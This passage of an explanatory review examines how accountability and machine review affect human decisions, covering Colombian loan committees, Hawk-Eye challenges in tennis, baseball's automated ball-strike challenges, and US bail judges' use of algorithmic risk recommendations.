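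The evidence that members worked harder before seeing the score is less direct than the evidence that they made more decisions. The research assistant recorded the total length of each discussion, but not how much of it came before the score. Paravisini and Schoar infer that most of the extra time came before the score, because committees rarely changed their minds after seeing it.

The difference between applications with and without scores was about eight percentage points in the first month, but had disappeared by the third. Paravisini and Schoar think that committees learned to guess the score from the file, and so began to handle applications without scores in the same way. The rise in decisions on those applications fits this explanation better than a loss of interest among members. But if committees worked harder only because a score was about to appear, guessing it privately should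 not have had the same effect. They may instead have got into the habit of settling difficult cases. Four months is too short to tell whether such a habit would last.

### What is known about stress

Paravisini and Schoar did not measure stress, so it is unclear whether the longer discussions were tense or absorbing. Skitka asked students in the flight task four questions about difficulty and comfort, including whether they felt nervous about their performance. Students with and without the aid gave similar answers overall. But nobody in that experiment was made accountable, so the answers cannot show whether accountability adds strain.

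Wilkins used a computer game in which 40 people shared resources with an automated partner. Half expected to be interviewed afterwards about their decisions, and the other half had been told that nobody was collecting data. The two groups differed in how much they shared and how they scored, but not significantly in their ratings of mental demand, effort or frustration. With only 20 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate increase in strain.

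Professionals' relationship with their evaluator may affect how stressful they find accountability. Hall (2015) cites research linking accountability to higher job satisfaction, but also to worse outcomes for employees with abusive supervisors. A nurse might welcome questions about an override from a colleague she trusts but dread them from a manager who humiliates staff.

### Accuracy, timing and an unknown preference

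Accountability seems most likely to improve work with an AI tool when people are held accountable for the accuracy of their decisions, know this before they decide, and don't know which answer the evaluator prefers. No experiment described here varied all three conditions together, so their relative importance is uncertain.

The freelancers on Upwork made more mistakes when their reliance was visible, even though they expected a specialist to judge their accuracy. They also thought the specialist would prefer less switching, which may explain the apparent contradiction. The Colombian committees, by contrast, received a risk score without a recommendation to approve or refuse, so nobody could calculate how often they had agreed with it.

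An employer could copy the bank's timing by asking for a first judgment before showing the tool's recommendation. This would add some time to every case and would be unsuitable where a delay could harm a patient. It might also make people defend their first answer, as Lerner and Tetlock's review suggests, unless they feel free to change it.

Keeping the evaluator's preference unknown is harder, because staff learn it from which decisions the evaluator questions. A branch manager who asks only about overrides will soon teach loan officers to agree with the tool. If she picks cases at random and asks the same questions about agreements and overrides, officers have a reason to prepare a good explanation for either.

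## Tennis and baseball officials whose calls a machine can overturn

Top-level tennis players gained the right to challenge officials' calls using a camera system in 2006, and Major League Baseball players gained a similar right in 2026. Tennis officials did not become reliably more accurate on close balls, but they made fewer mistakes that are awkward to correct and more that are easier to correct. Baseball umpires moved closer to the machine's standard. Researchers in both sports measured officials' calls and mistakes, but not their stress, effort or sense of autonomy.

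Sport is useful to study because cameras measure the right answer for every call, even those nobody challenges, whereas a bank can't check whether the loans it refused would have been repaid. Reversals are also public, since the crowd and the television audience see the machine's answer at the same time as the official does.

Officials make their calls without seeing a recommendation from the machine. A player may then object, and the machine's answer replaces the official's. The evidence is therefore about how people decide when they expect a correction, not whether they follow or override advice.

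### How Hawk-Eye review works in tennis

The men's professional tour first used Hawk-Eye review in March 2006. Hawk-Eye reconstructs the ball's path from images taken by six to ten cameras, with an average error of 3.6 mm for a ball about 67 mm wide. When a player challenged a call, a large screen in the stadium showed where the ball had landed. Each player had two or three challenges per set and kept a challenge if it succeeded.

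In *AI Oversight and Human Mistakes*, Almog, Gauriot and colleagues (2024) compared officials' calls before and after tournaments let players challenge them using Hawk-Eye. Lead author David Almog also ran the freelancer experiments. The November 2026 revision covers 698 men's singles matches from 2005 to 2008, 109 of them played without review. Hawk-Eye was already recording those 109 matches, but players could not yet use it to challenge calls. The researchers do not know whether officials were aware of the recording.

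The Hawk-Eye data contain the position of each bounce but not the official's call, so the researchers worked out the calls from what happened next. For example, if a player hit a ball out and still won the point, someone had wrongly called it in. For matches with review, they added records of players' challenges to recover the original call. When they checked video of 43 matches, they found that they had correctly matched 136 of 144 challenges to points.

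The results describe the whole crew rather than individual officials, because up to ten officials work on a match and the chair umpire can correct the line judges.

### Fewer mistaken "out" calls, more mistaken "in" calls

Before tournaments introduced review, officials were wrong on 0.61% of all bounces but on 33% of those within 20 mm of the line. The table shows how the mistake rate changed afterwards, adjusted for differences such as ball speed, score and tournament round.

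| Where the ball landed | Possible mistake | Change in mistake rate (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out, by up to 20 mm | Calling it in | +8.6 | −0.1 to +16.3 |
| In, by up to 20 mm | Calling it out | −4.1 | −11.4 to +4.0 |
| In, by 20 to 40 mm | Calling it out | −7.7 | −13.6 to −1.3 |
| Anywhere within 100 mm | Either | −1.1 | About −2.7 to +0.5 |

Neither change within 20 mm is conclusive on its own. The evidence for a shift comes mainly from comparing the two sides of the line. The change for balls just outside was 14.5 points higher than the average change for the two groups just inside, a gap that is unlikely to arise by chance.

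The overall mistake rate fell by 1.1 percentage points from 13.6%, which could easily be due to chance. The January 2024 version presented this as a real improvement of 8%. The November 2026 version more cautiously concludes that the mix of mistakes changed and that there is no evidence that average accuracy declined.

The mistake rate fell by 2.3 percentage points on shots other than serves that landed within 100 mm of the line. On serves it did not change overall, but it rose by 7.3 points, from about 32%, on those within 20 mm. Officials know when a serve is coming and roughly where it will land, so they may already have been concentrating as hard as they could on serves, with more room to improve during rallies. This would fit the idea that review raises effort, but nobody measured attention, and the difference between serves and other shots might be due to chance.

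Officials' average accuracy does not suggest that they relaxed and relied on the machine to catch their errors. Doing so would have been risky, because players challenged so few mistakes that review corrected only 28% of those within 100 mm of the line.

### Why a mistaken "out" call is harder to put right

The rules for correcting a tennis call treat wrongly calling a ball in differently from wrongly calling it out. If an official wrongly calls a ball in and the player's challenge succeeds, the point ends and the challenger wins it, as should have happened with a correct call.

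A mistaken "out" call stops play, and the players can't resume the rally where it stopped. The umpire has to judge whether the challenger's opponent had a real chance of returning the ball. If so, the players replay the point; otherwise, the challenger wins it. Either ruling can infuriate one of the players, in front of a crowd that has just seen the official make a mistake. An official who is unsure can avoid this by calling the ball in.

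Almog and colleagues think officials were trying to avoid it, and the direction of the shift supports this view. Officials might also have feared for their careers, but the researchers wrote in the 2024 version that they had no evidence, even anecdotal, that organisers punished officials for calls that led to replays.

This adds to the research on accountability. Officials knew beforehand that they would answer only for accuracy, which should favour careful work. But the correction procedure made one kind of mistake more unpleasant than the other, and that seems to have been enough to change their calls. A hospital could unintentionally create a similar imbalance if a doctor who wrongly dismissed a warning had to attend a review meeting, while a doctor who wrongly accepted one only had to cancel a test.

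### What officials do after a reversal

Officials also reacted to corrections during a match. Almog and colleagues compared calls made after successful challenges with calls made after failed ones, because both interrupt the match but officials learn they were wrong only from a successful one.

After the system changed an "out" call to "in", officials became more likely to call later close balls in. The shift was 11.5 percentage points larger than after a failed challenge to an "out" call. After a change from "in" to "out", they became more likely to call close balls out, by 6.7 points more than after a failed challenge, though this result is less certain. Some estimates suggest that a reversed "out" call had the stronger effect, as expected if that mistake was more embarrassing, but the comparison with failed challenges does not clearly support this.

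Another possible reason, besides embarrassment, is that officials learn from the feedback. A line judge who finds out that a ball she saw as out was in may reasonably doubt her view of that line and call the next close ball in, even if the reversal did not bother her.

### Telling a moved threshold from sharper eyes

Signal detection theory, a framework from psychology, helps describe these changes. It separates a person's sensitivity (how well they can tell two possibilities apart) from their threshold, or criterion (how much evidence they need before choosing one of them). An official whose threshold changes will make different mistakes, even if their sensitivity stays the same.

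Suppose 100 balls land 10 mm inside the line and another 100 land 10 mm outside it. An official sees each ball's position with a random error that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 mm. The official calls a ball in if it appears to land inside a threshold.

| Official | Mistaken "out" calls | Mistaken "in" calls | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold on the line | 16 | 16 | 32 |
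| Threshold 5 mm outside the line | 7 | 31 | 38 |
| Threshold on the line, error reduced to 7.5 mm | 9 | 9 | 18 |
| Threshold 5 mm outside, error reduced to 7.5 mm | 2 | 25 | 27 |

Moving the threshold outwards leads to fewer mistaken "out" calls but more mistaken "in" calls, and here it increases the total number of mistakes. Seeing the ball better reduces both kinds. An official who moves the threshold outwards and also sees better makes fewer mistakes in total than at the start but more mistaken "in" calls, so an employer who looked only at total accuracy would miss the change.

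The best threshold depends on how much the official minds each kind of mistake. In the example, a ball that appears to land *x* mm inside the line is e^(0.2*x*) times as likely to have landed in as out. If a mistaken "out" call is *k* times as unpleasant for the official as a mistaken "in" call, the official should call the ball in whenever *k* × e^(0.2*x*) is greater than 1, which puts the threshold 5 × ln *k* mm outside the line. The threshold is the line itself if the official minds both mistakes equally (*k* = 1), and about 3.5 mm outside it if the official minds a mistaken "out" call twice as much (*k* = 2).

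The same framework can describe the real calls within 100 mm of the line. Before review, officials correctly called 84.9% of the balls that landed in, and wrongly called "in" 12.4% of those that landed out. With review, the figures were 88.2% and 13.2%. The usual measure of sensitivity, *d′*, converts each percentage into a position on a bell curve and takes the difference between the two positions. It rose from 2.19 to 2.30, a change that could be due to chance. The threshold moved from slightly favouring "out" to slightly favouring "in". These figures use the raw counts, without adjusting for differences between tournaments.

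The officials' new threshold for calling a ball "out" was not necessarily worse. Before review, 8.3% of calls within 100 mm of the line were mistaken "out" calls and 5.6% were mistaken "in" calls. With review, the shares were almost equal, at 6.3% and 6.2%. Officials seem to have gone too far only on the closest balls. Among balls within 20 mm of the line, they called about 49% "in" before review, when about 52% had landed in. With review, they called about 55% "in", although the share that landed in had hardly changed.

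### The inferred cost of being overruled

The 2024 version also estimated how much officials disliked being overruled. It used a model of rational inattention, in which people decide how closely to look by weighing the effort against the consequences of a mistake. Almog and colleagues used calls made before review was introduced to estimate how hard it was for officials to judge a ball correctly. They then estimated how much officials would have to dislike being overruled to explain the calls made with review. They concluded that officials cared twice as much about mistaken "out" calls as they had before.

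This figure is inferred from officials' calls. No one asked officials how they felt or measured their heart rate before a replay. The model treats the change in calls as a result of the psychological burden of being overruled, so anything else that made officials favour "in" would also raise the estimate. For instance, they may have thought it fairer to let play continue when a challenge could settle the matter afterwards, which would involve no shame and perhaps no stress.

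### What review is worth once people adjust to it

The November 2026 version discusses what the shift in mistakes means for an organisation deciding whether to buy such a system. An obvious method, which Almog and colleagues call the engineering benchmark, is to count the mistakes people make now and work out how many the machine would correct. This assumes that people will keep making the same mistakes.

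For every 100 calls within 100 mm of the line, officials made 13.9 mistakes before machine review was introduced. If review had been in place then and had corrected the same fraction of each kind of mistake as it later did, it would have removed 3.7 and left 10.2. Once review was introduced, officials made 12.5 mistakes, review corrected 3.5, and 9.0 remained. Review corrected slightly fewer mistakes than in the hypothetical case, but fewer remained because officials made fewer to begin with.

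The value of this result depends on how much harm each mistake does. Let *w* be the loss from a mistake that stands, *k* the loss from correcting a mistake that review catches (not the *k* of the earlier example), and η the fraction of mistakes that review catches. The average loss per initial mistake is then (1 − η)*w* + η*k*. In tennis, *k* matters because a replayed point takes time and annoys players.

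Hawk-Eye cost up to $50,000 per court per week in 2007, or about $80 per close call. The table shows how much harm one mistaken "out" call would have to do for the system to be worth this price.

| Assumption | If officials' calls did not change | With officials' actual calls |
|---|---|---|
| Both mistakes do equal harm, and corrections cost nothing | $2,174 | $1,645 |
| Both do equal harm, and a correction costs as much as the mistake | Never worth it | $5,650 |
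| A mistaken "in" call does ten times the harm, and corrections cost nothing | $386 | $435 |

Officials' response makes review more worthwhile under the first two assumptions but less worthwhile under the third, because officials made more of the mistake that does most harm. Their response starts to make review less worthwhile once a mistaken "in" call does roughly four times as much harm as a mistaken "out" call.

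A ratio of ten to one is unrealistic in tennis but not in medicine, where missing a tumour may be far worse than ordering an unnecessary scan. If review made doctors more reluctant to risk false alarms, a hospital's total errors could fall while patients came to more harm. The dollar amounts are illustrations, because the calculation uses unadjusted figures and treats the whole difference between the two sets of matches as an effect of review.

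### How far the tennis result can be trusted

Tournaments adopted review over time rather than by random assignment, and in the data, those with review differ from those without it. A leading official from that period told the researchers that training, assessment and the pool of umpires had stayed stable, which rules out some other explanations.

A stricter test compares each tournament with and without review, leaving out those that appear in the data only one way. The gap between the two sides of the line then falls from 14.5 to 10.2 points and could be due to chance, partly because only 17 of the 35 tournament editions remain. The shift towards "in" calls is therefore plausible and in the direction expected from the rules of correction, but its size is uncertain.

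### Baseball's challenge system

Baseball offers far more data. When a batter does not swing, the umpire behind home plate decides whether the pitch passed through the strike zone, an invisible box above the plate. If it did, the umpire calls a strike, which helps the pitcher, and otherwise a ball, which helps the batter.

Since 2026, the batter, pitcher or catcher has been able to challenge a ball or strike call immediately by tapping their helmet or cap. The Automated Ball-Strike System (ABS) displays the pitch's position and decides the call. Each team starts with two challenges and loses one only when a challenge fails. According to *Inside Baseball* (2026), the league spent seven years refining the technology and winning support for it. In a league survey in 2024, 47% of fans preferred challenges, 30% wanted human umpires alone and 23% wanted full automation. Players and managers also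 strongly preferred challenges to full automation.

Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) analysed 4,114,256 pitches that umpires called between 2015 and August 2026 in *When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic*. They also had records of 8,447 challenges from 2026, about four per game. The automated system overturned 53.6% of the challenged calls. Blum (2026) reports in *Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut* that the share for the whole season was 54%, and that catchers' challenges succeeded far more often than batters'.

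Players challenge the calls they think are mistakes, so this does not mean that umpires are wrong half the time. Players also leave many mistakes unchallenged. When an umpire wrongly called a strike on a pitch one to three inches outside the zone, batters with a challenge left used it only 19 to 30% of the time. When an umpire wrongly called a ball on a pitch one to three inches inside the zone, the fielding side challenged 31 to 65% of the time. An umpire who judged their own work by the day's challenges would therefore get an inaccurate impression of it.

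### Where umpires drew the edge of the zone

Lee and colleagues measured threshold and sensitivity separately. For a pitch whose centre is *d* inches inside the edge of a fixed reference zone, they modelled the chance that the umpire calls a strike as

1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(*d* + α) ÷ σ)).

Here α is how far outside the reference edge the umpire's own boundary lies, and σ is how gradually the calls change from balls to strikes. A smaller σ means sharper judgment. If σ is one inch and the umpire's boundary is an inch too wide, a pitch half an inch outside the zone has a 62% chance of being called a strike. Moving the boundary to the right place lowers that chance to 38%, but it also raises the chance that a pitch half an inch inside the zone is wrongly called a ball, from 18% to 38%.

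Umpires' calls had been changing for years before challenges arrived, so Lee and colleagues projected the 2015 to 2025 trend to 2026 and compared it with that year's calls. The boundary of the called strike zone had moved inwards, towards the automated zone, by more than the trend predicted, both overall and at every edge except the top. The boundary's sharpness stayed close to its existing trend.

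The kinds of mistakes umpires made fit this description. The table covers pitches within three inches of an edge of the strike zone and applies the 2026 zone to every season.

| Type of pitch | Outside the zone but called a strike, 2015–2025 | Same, 2026 | Inside the zone but called a ball, 2015–2025 | Same, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-seam fastball | 41.9% | 25.0% | 15.3% | 15.4% |
| Curveball | 43.5% | 29.2% | 14.3% | 15.5% |
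| Changeup | 40.8% | 20.2% | 13.3% | 18.1% |

Nearly all the improvement came from pitches outside the zone. If umpires had only shifted their calls inward, they should have made more mistakes on pitches inside it, as they did with changeups, a slower pitch meant to look like a fastball. For fastballs, the gradual improvement in umpires' judgment over the decade may have offset this. Comparing with an 11-year average also makes the change look larger than comparing with the most recent seasons would.

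Umpires also treated players more evenly in 2026. Before then, batters who had been selected several times for the All-Star game, an honour for the best players, tended to get a smaller strike zone, which favoured them, and pitchers with such records tended to get a larger one. These gaps narrowed, most clearly for batters. But umpires still called the widest zone when a batter had three balls and no strikes, and the tightest when a batter had no balls and two strikes. Review may therefore reduce some biases and leave others almost unchanged.

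### Corrections that wore off by the next game

Lee and colleagues examined how umpires reacted to individual corrections by comparing pitches after an overturned call with pitches after a failed challenge, within the same game and at the same edge of the zone. When the system changed a ball to a strike, implying that the umpire's zone was too tight, the umpire's boundary moved outwards. When it changed a strike to a ball, the boundary seemed to move inwards, but this result could be due to chance. The adjustments were mostly at the edge where the call was corrected, and umpires' judgment did not become sharper.

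Neither adjustment was detectable by the start of the umpire's next game, although the data cannot rule out a small lasting effect. Umpires may have made a quick, deliberate correction and then returned to their usual zone. Tennis officials reacted similarly, moving away from the mistake the machine had just exposed. In both sports, players chose which calls to challenge, so overturned and upheld calls may have differed in other ways too.

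The larger shift over the season could have come from training, practice with the new zone, or umpires' knowledge that a player might challenge any call. The brief adjustments do not easily explain it.

### Learning a new zone or avoiding a public correction

Baseball introduced challenges and a new definition of the strike zone in the same season. The old rulebook zone depended on the batter's stance, while the automated zone is a flat rectangle 17 inches wide that runs from 27% to 53.5% of the batter's height. Lee and colleagues measured all seasons against one reference zone and adjusted for the official definitions, but they accept that the shift could reflect review, the new zone or both. There was also no comparison group, because all umpires began working with challenges at the same time.

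The change may have begun before players could challenge calls. The sports site FanSided reports that umpires were already calling fewer borderline strikes in 2025, and links this to the system's approaching arrival. If umpires did adjust in advance, the trend to 2025 already includes part of the system's effect, so the comparison with 2026 understates it. If the decline had another cause, such as different instructions from the league, the comparison would overstate the effect.

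*Avoiding Being Caught* (2026), a working paper by Michopoulos, Newberry and colleagues on strike calling under the new system, is named after a motive umpires may have besides learning the new zone. An umpire with this motive would pay most attention to mistakes that players are likely to challenge, rather than trying to get every pitch right, as an umpire learning the zone would.

The two motives are hard to separate in Lee and colleagues' results. The fielding side challenges more readily than batters do, so a mistaken ball call is more likely to be publicly corrected than an equally large mistake on a strike call. This gives a nervous umpire a reason to call more strikes, yet umpires called fewer. But most of their mistakes near the edge of the zone had been strikes called on pitches outside it, so calling fewer strikes was also an obvious way to reduce reversals. A clearer test would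 compare the same umpire when a team still has challenges and when it has none left, with the pitch, zone and cameras the same, so that only the risk of a reversal differs.

### From stadiums to ordinary workplaces

Both sports recorded officials' decisions before they introduced challenges, so neither shows the effect of starting to record professionals' decisions. Baseball had monitored umpires with cameras for years. Lee and colleagues cite a 2019 study by John Charles Bradbury, which found some evidence that monitoring by one earlier system, QuesTec, reduced shirking. Challenges then allowed players to have a call reversed publicly during the game. A hospital that quietly stores doctors' disagreements with an AI tool doesn't publicly reverse their decisions, so it might see a weaker response.

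Officials also have unusually little private information. A line judge watches the same bounce that Hawk-Eye tracks, and Hawk-Eye is nearly always right. Almog and colleagues expect their results to apply best where the machine is highly accurate, since people corrected by a less reliable one can reasonably dispute its answer or blame it for the reversal. A false correction might be less embarrassing than a true one, but more frustrating.

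How officials felt about this is unknown. Public correction might make the job more stressful, because mistakes now appear on a large screen. It might also be a relief, because an error no longer has to decide a match and an angry player can challenge a call instead of arguing. Officials could have changed their calls in the same way whether they felt stressed or relieved, and different officials may have felt differently.

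## American bail judges under public scrutiny

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant can go home before trial and on what conditions. In many courts the judge first sees a risk score, a recommendation or both, and is free to override them. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that just before a competitive partisan election, judges facing the vote became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, then returned to their usual practice soon afterwards. The studies of bail described here measured judges' decisions and what defendants did after release, but not judges' stress, effort or felt autonomy.

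### The mistake that voters can see

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* describes a large mid-Atlantic city where bail judges must by law release most defendants while keeping pretrial misconduct low. Misconduct means missing a court date or being arrested for a new crime. The judge receives a report with two scores from 1 to 6, one for each kind of misconduct, and a recommendation to release or detain. Judges usually decide from this report before the hearing, which tends to last less than five minutes. They may override the recommendation for any reason, and do so in 12% of cases where the tool recommends release and 54% where it recommends detention.

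If a judge releases someone who then commits a violent crime, reporters can find out who signed the order. A needless detention, like a mistaken refusal of a loan, goes undetected. Bail judges therefore have a reason to err towards detention, much as tennis officials shifted towards errors that were easier to correct.

Overriding a risk assessment can add to the blame when a decision goes wrong. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, describes a Milwaukee district attorney who faced calls for removal over low bail for a person who later committed a lethal crime. Critics objected in part that the bail did not fit the risk assessment.

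Many American judges have to worry about such criticism. According to the Center for Effective Government at the University of Chicago, 87% of the roughly 10,000 state trial and appeal judges face voters at some point while in office.

### Judges before and after an election

The election study covers 38,953 bail hearings between November 2016 and July 2019. Of the 55 judges, 17 were up for re-election in 2017 and 38 were not. Over the whole period, the tool recommended detention in 20% of each group's cases, and each group overrode the tool in 23% of cases.

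Angelova and colleagues compared how the two groups' decisions changed in each quarter, from a year before the general election to a year after it. In an invented example, judges up for re-election usually release 68% of high-risk defendants but only 58% just before the vote, while the other judges go from 67% to 65%. The first group's rate falls by 10 percentage points and the second's by two, so the estimated effect of the election would be a fall of eight points. This comparison removes the effect of anything that influenced all the judges equally, such as a local rise in crime. The researchers also looked for changes in the mix of cases, since a judge who heard more serious cases before the election would detain more people for that reason alone.

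In their abstract, Angelova and colleagues describe the real increase in following detention recommendations as large but give no figure, and their online appendix presents the estimates only as graphs. The increase was temporary, whereas judges would probably have kept following the tool if the election had led them to study it more closely and learn to trust it. Their legal powers did not change, so they could still release high-risk defendants but did so less often during that time.

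Rates of pretrial misconduct hardly changed, and Angelova and colleagues conclude that this kind of scrutiny does not lead judges to use algorithms more effectively. But the data might have missed a small benefit. Detaining an extra 10 in every 100 high-risk defendants would mean detaining only two more in every 100 defendants overall. Even if 30% of those extra detainees would otherwise have missed court or been rearrested, misconduct would fall by only 0.6 percentage points. The judges up for re-election heard fewer than 900 cases in an average quarter, too few to detect a change of that size reliably. An agreement rate would also reveal little about such a change, because it would rise by just two points while many more high-risk defendants went to jail.

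Judges may also have become harsher without caring much about the tool. The main finding does not rule this out, because it concerns high-risk defendants, whom a harsher judge and a judge who deferred to the tool would both detain. Results for low-risk defendants would help to settle the question, because a harsher judge would detain more of them and a judge who deferred to the tool would detain fewer. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, by the same three researchers, reports that the less accurate judges became more likely to detain low-risk defendants, against the tool's advice, after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on pretrial release. In both situations judges moved towards the decision that could not embarrass them, whether that meant following the tool or overriding it.

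An election both raises public attention and puts the judge's job at risk, so the study can't show which of these mattered. Participants in Almog's Prolific experiment changed their behaviour for a reviewer with no power over their pay, but became less willing to follow advice. Bail judges about to retire would make a useful comparison, since the press could still criticise them but voters could not remove them.

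Voters also see less of a judge's record than most evaluators of a decision log do. A manager with the full log could try to infer a judge's ability from the pattern of overrides, but voters mostly hear about an override when a release has gone wrong. A judge can therefore override many recommendations to release without attracting attention.

### Recommendations as cover for lenient decisions

A recommendation can also protect a judge who wants to be lenient. Albright studied a change in Kentucky. Courts there have used pretrial risk assessments since 1976, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides how algorithms and humans interact in judges decisions about bail*. During the period Albright studied, a checklist scored each defendant from 0 to 24. A score of up to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 or more as high. A court officer could give the judge the risk level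 by phone, and the judge then set bail in a few minutes.

In June 2011 a new state law recommended that judges not require money for release when the risk was low or moderate. It made no recommendation for high-risk defendants and did not change how officers calculated risk. Judges could still require money if they gave a reason, even one as brief as "flight risk". Albright could therefore study what happened when judges who already had access to the risk level also received a recommendation.

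The data cover about 131,000 cases. Before the law took effect, 31% of low- and moderate-risk defendants were released without money bail. Afterward, that share rose by 15 percentage points relative to the share for high-risk defendants. Part of this rise might have come from the risk levels themselves, because the law also required officers and judges to discuss them, which had been optional.

Albright dealt with this by comparing defendants on either side of the line between moderate and high risk. Someone with 13 points is hardly safer than someone with 14, but the law recommended leniency only for the first. Under the new law, crossing from 14 points to 13 raised the chance of lenient bail by 12.7 percentage points. Before the law, the gap was already 6.5 points, partly because "moderate" sounds better than "high". The 6.2-point difference is the first estimate of the recommendation's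 effect. Albright then estimated that judges had considered the risk level in about 80% of cases before the law, and adjusted for the rest. This gave an effect of 4.6 to 6.2 points, an increase of 30 to 40% for these borderline cases.

The simplest cases support the same conclusion. People arrested for minor offences with no risk factors were obviously low risk, so judges learned almost nothing new from the recommendation. The share of this group given lenient bail still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%.

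Albright argues that the recommendation gave judges reputational cover. If a released defendant committed a crime, the judge could point to a rule that the legislature had written. Albright quotes a report that New York judges, after bail reform there, often said in court that they had released people only because the law forced them to. A 2024 study by David Hausman, which Albright cites, found that US immigration officers released half as many people after their software stopped recommending release. But the software's risk predictions changed at the same time, so the Kentucky study better isolates the effect of the recommendation.

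The Kentucky results are consistent with judges using the recommendation as cover, but they don't prove it, because nobody measured what the judges feared. Some judges may instead have felt they should respect the legislature's wishes, or found it easier to agree because only an override required a reason. All three explanations would produce similar figures. Researchers could distinguish them by checking whether the recommendation had a larger effect on judges who were about to face voters.

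Protecting judges from blame also helped defendants less than the increase in lenient bail might suggest. A brief from the American Constitution Society (2018) found that reforms in Kentucky and Virginia had little or no effect on incarceration rates. The two findings are compatible because some defendants can pay money bail and go home anyway, so removing the payment saves them money but does not change how many people are in jail.

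Kentucky's line between moderate and high risk was a policy choice. It produced lenient recommendations in 90% of cases, whereas judges had been lenient in only 32%. Albright calculates that a line at 4 points would have matched what judges were already doing. The same decisions would then have overridden far fewer recommendations. A low agreement rate may therefore mean that judges and legislators disagree about how many people to release, even if they would rank the defendants by risk in the same order.

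### How a recommendation becomes costly to ignore

McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, turn the fear of departing from advice into a model. Let *a* be the harm from jailing someone who would have caused no trouble, and *b* the harm from releasing someone who commits misconduct. A judge who weighs only these harms should release a defendant whose risk of misconduct is at or below

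*a* ÷ (*a* + *b*).

Now suppose the tool recommends detention, and the judge expects to suffer an extra personal cost, *d*, if a release against this advice goes wrong. The highest risk at which the judge will release someone falls to

*a* ÷ (*a* + *b* + *d*).

If *a* and *b* are both 1 and *d* is 2, the threshold drops from 50% to 25%. The table shows what happens to a defendant whose risk the judge estimates at 40% after considering the recommendation.

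| | Expected cost of release to the judge | Expected cost of detention to the judge | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra cost for departing from the advice | 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 | 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 | Release |
| Extra cost of 2 if the release goes wrong | 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 | 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 | Detain |

In both rows, the judge believes the defendant will probably cause no trouble. Detention does more expected harm than release (0.6 against 0.4), but it is now the safer choice for the judge. A judge who was certain the defendant was harmless would still release them, so the extra penalty matters most in doubtful cases.

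Albright's idea of cover works through the same threshold. Suppose public anger raises the judge's penalty for every bad release from 1 to 3, whatever the tool recommends. The judge will then release only people with a risk of 25% or less. If a recommendation to release removes the blame, the threshold returns to the correct 50%. A recommendation can therefore correct the decisions of a judge who is too afraid of releasing people, as well as distort those of a judge who weighed the harms properly.

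McLaughlin and Spiess give two reasons why people might be reluctant to depart from advice. They might fear an audit or a public backlash, or they might be loss averse, meaning that they feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain. A loss-averse judge who treats the recommendation as the normal choice may feel worse about an error made by departing from it, even if the decision is never logged and nobody else learns of it. The election study is better evidence that the audience matters, because the pressure on judges rose and fell while they used the same kind of recommendation.

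In the model, the tool's designer can also issue fewer detention recommendations if judges are too reluctant to override them. The tool can return "don't know" in borderline cases, or withhold the score. Withholding the score gives the judge less information, but it leaves no default to depart from and no override to log. McLaughlin and Spiess show that when the pressure to agree is strong enough, giving no recommendation can be better than giving one.

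The model assumes that the judge interprets all the available information correctly, though many real judges don't. Under that assumption, agreeing with the tool more often because of this pressure can never improve decisions.

### How good the judges' overrides were

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (*Review of Economic Studies*, 2025) reports that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, while the other 10% did better. Its 2023 version covers 37,855 cases and 62 judges. The researchers could not just count how often the algorithm would have been right, because needless detentions cannot be observed.

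The researchers solved this by using the court's shift system, which assigned judges to cases more or less at random. Because the judges saw similar defendants, differences in their results came from their decisions. The researchers plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the people that judge released, then extended the line to a release rate of 100% to estimate how much misconduct there would be if judges released everyone. They repeated this for defendants below each risk score to see how the algorithm would have done at different release rates. They could then compare each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, so that lenient judges did not look bad merely for being lenient.

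Misconduct was on average 2.4 percentage points higher under the judges than it would have been if the algorithm had released the same share of defendants. An estimated 69% of the judges (standard error 14 points) did worse than if they had released the same number of people at random. Of the people judges released, 15.9% committed misconduct, compared with an estimated 14.7% if every defendant had been released, so the judges were jailing many people who were safer than some of those they let go.

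The method's reliability depends on how accurate the extended line is. Some judges released nearly everyone with a low score, so the line did not have to extend far for those groups. A more cautious analysis, which used worst-case assumptions for part of the data, still found that at least 87% of judges did worse than the algorithm. Different priorities don't seem to explain the result. When the researchers counted serious crimes more heavily than missed court dates, the share was 91%.

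Skill also persisted, with a correlation of 0.64 between a judge's performance in the first and second halves of their cases. The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others and for defendants who looked similar on paper, but they seem to have made better use of information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they gave more importance to mental health, drug use and defendants' finances, while the less accurate judges gave more importance to demographic factors such as race. The less accurate judges also put too much weight on details that did little to predict misconduct, such as an address in another state.

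### What pressure to agree would gain and lose

These figures can be used to estimate what would happen if judges in this city felt more pressure to agree with the tool. The tool recommended release for about 84 of every 100 defendants and detention for 16. The table uses the judges' actual override rates and assumes that pressure removes certain overrides.

| | Released, per 100 defendants | Agreement rate |
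|---|---|---|
| Judges' actual decisions | 83 | 81% |
| Judges follow every recommendation | 84 | 100% |
| Judges follow every recommendation to detain, and override the others as before | 74 | 90% |
| Judges follow every recommendation to release, and override the others as before | 93 | 91% |

If judges always followed the tool, they would release almost the same number of defendants, but some of the people released would be different. The researchers estimate a misconduct rate of 13.8% among the people the tool recommends releasing. Misconduct would therefore fall from about 13 to about 12 of every 100 defendants, while one more person would be released. The gain would come from ending overrides in both directions.

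Public blame is unlikely to produce it, because blame only discourages judges from releasing people the tool says to detain. In the third row, the agreement rate improves, but the number of people in jail rises from 17 to 26 of every 100 defendants. The ten low-risk people whom judges detain against the tool's advice stay in jail, because nobody campaigns against a judge for detaining them. The last two rows have nearly the same agreement rate, but one has almost four times as many people in jail as the other.

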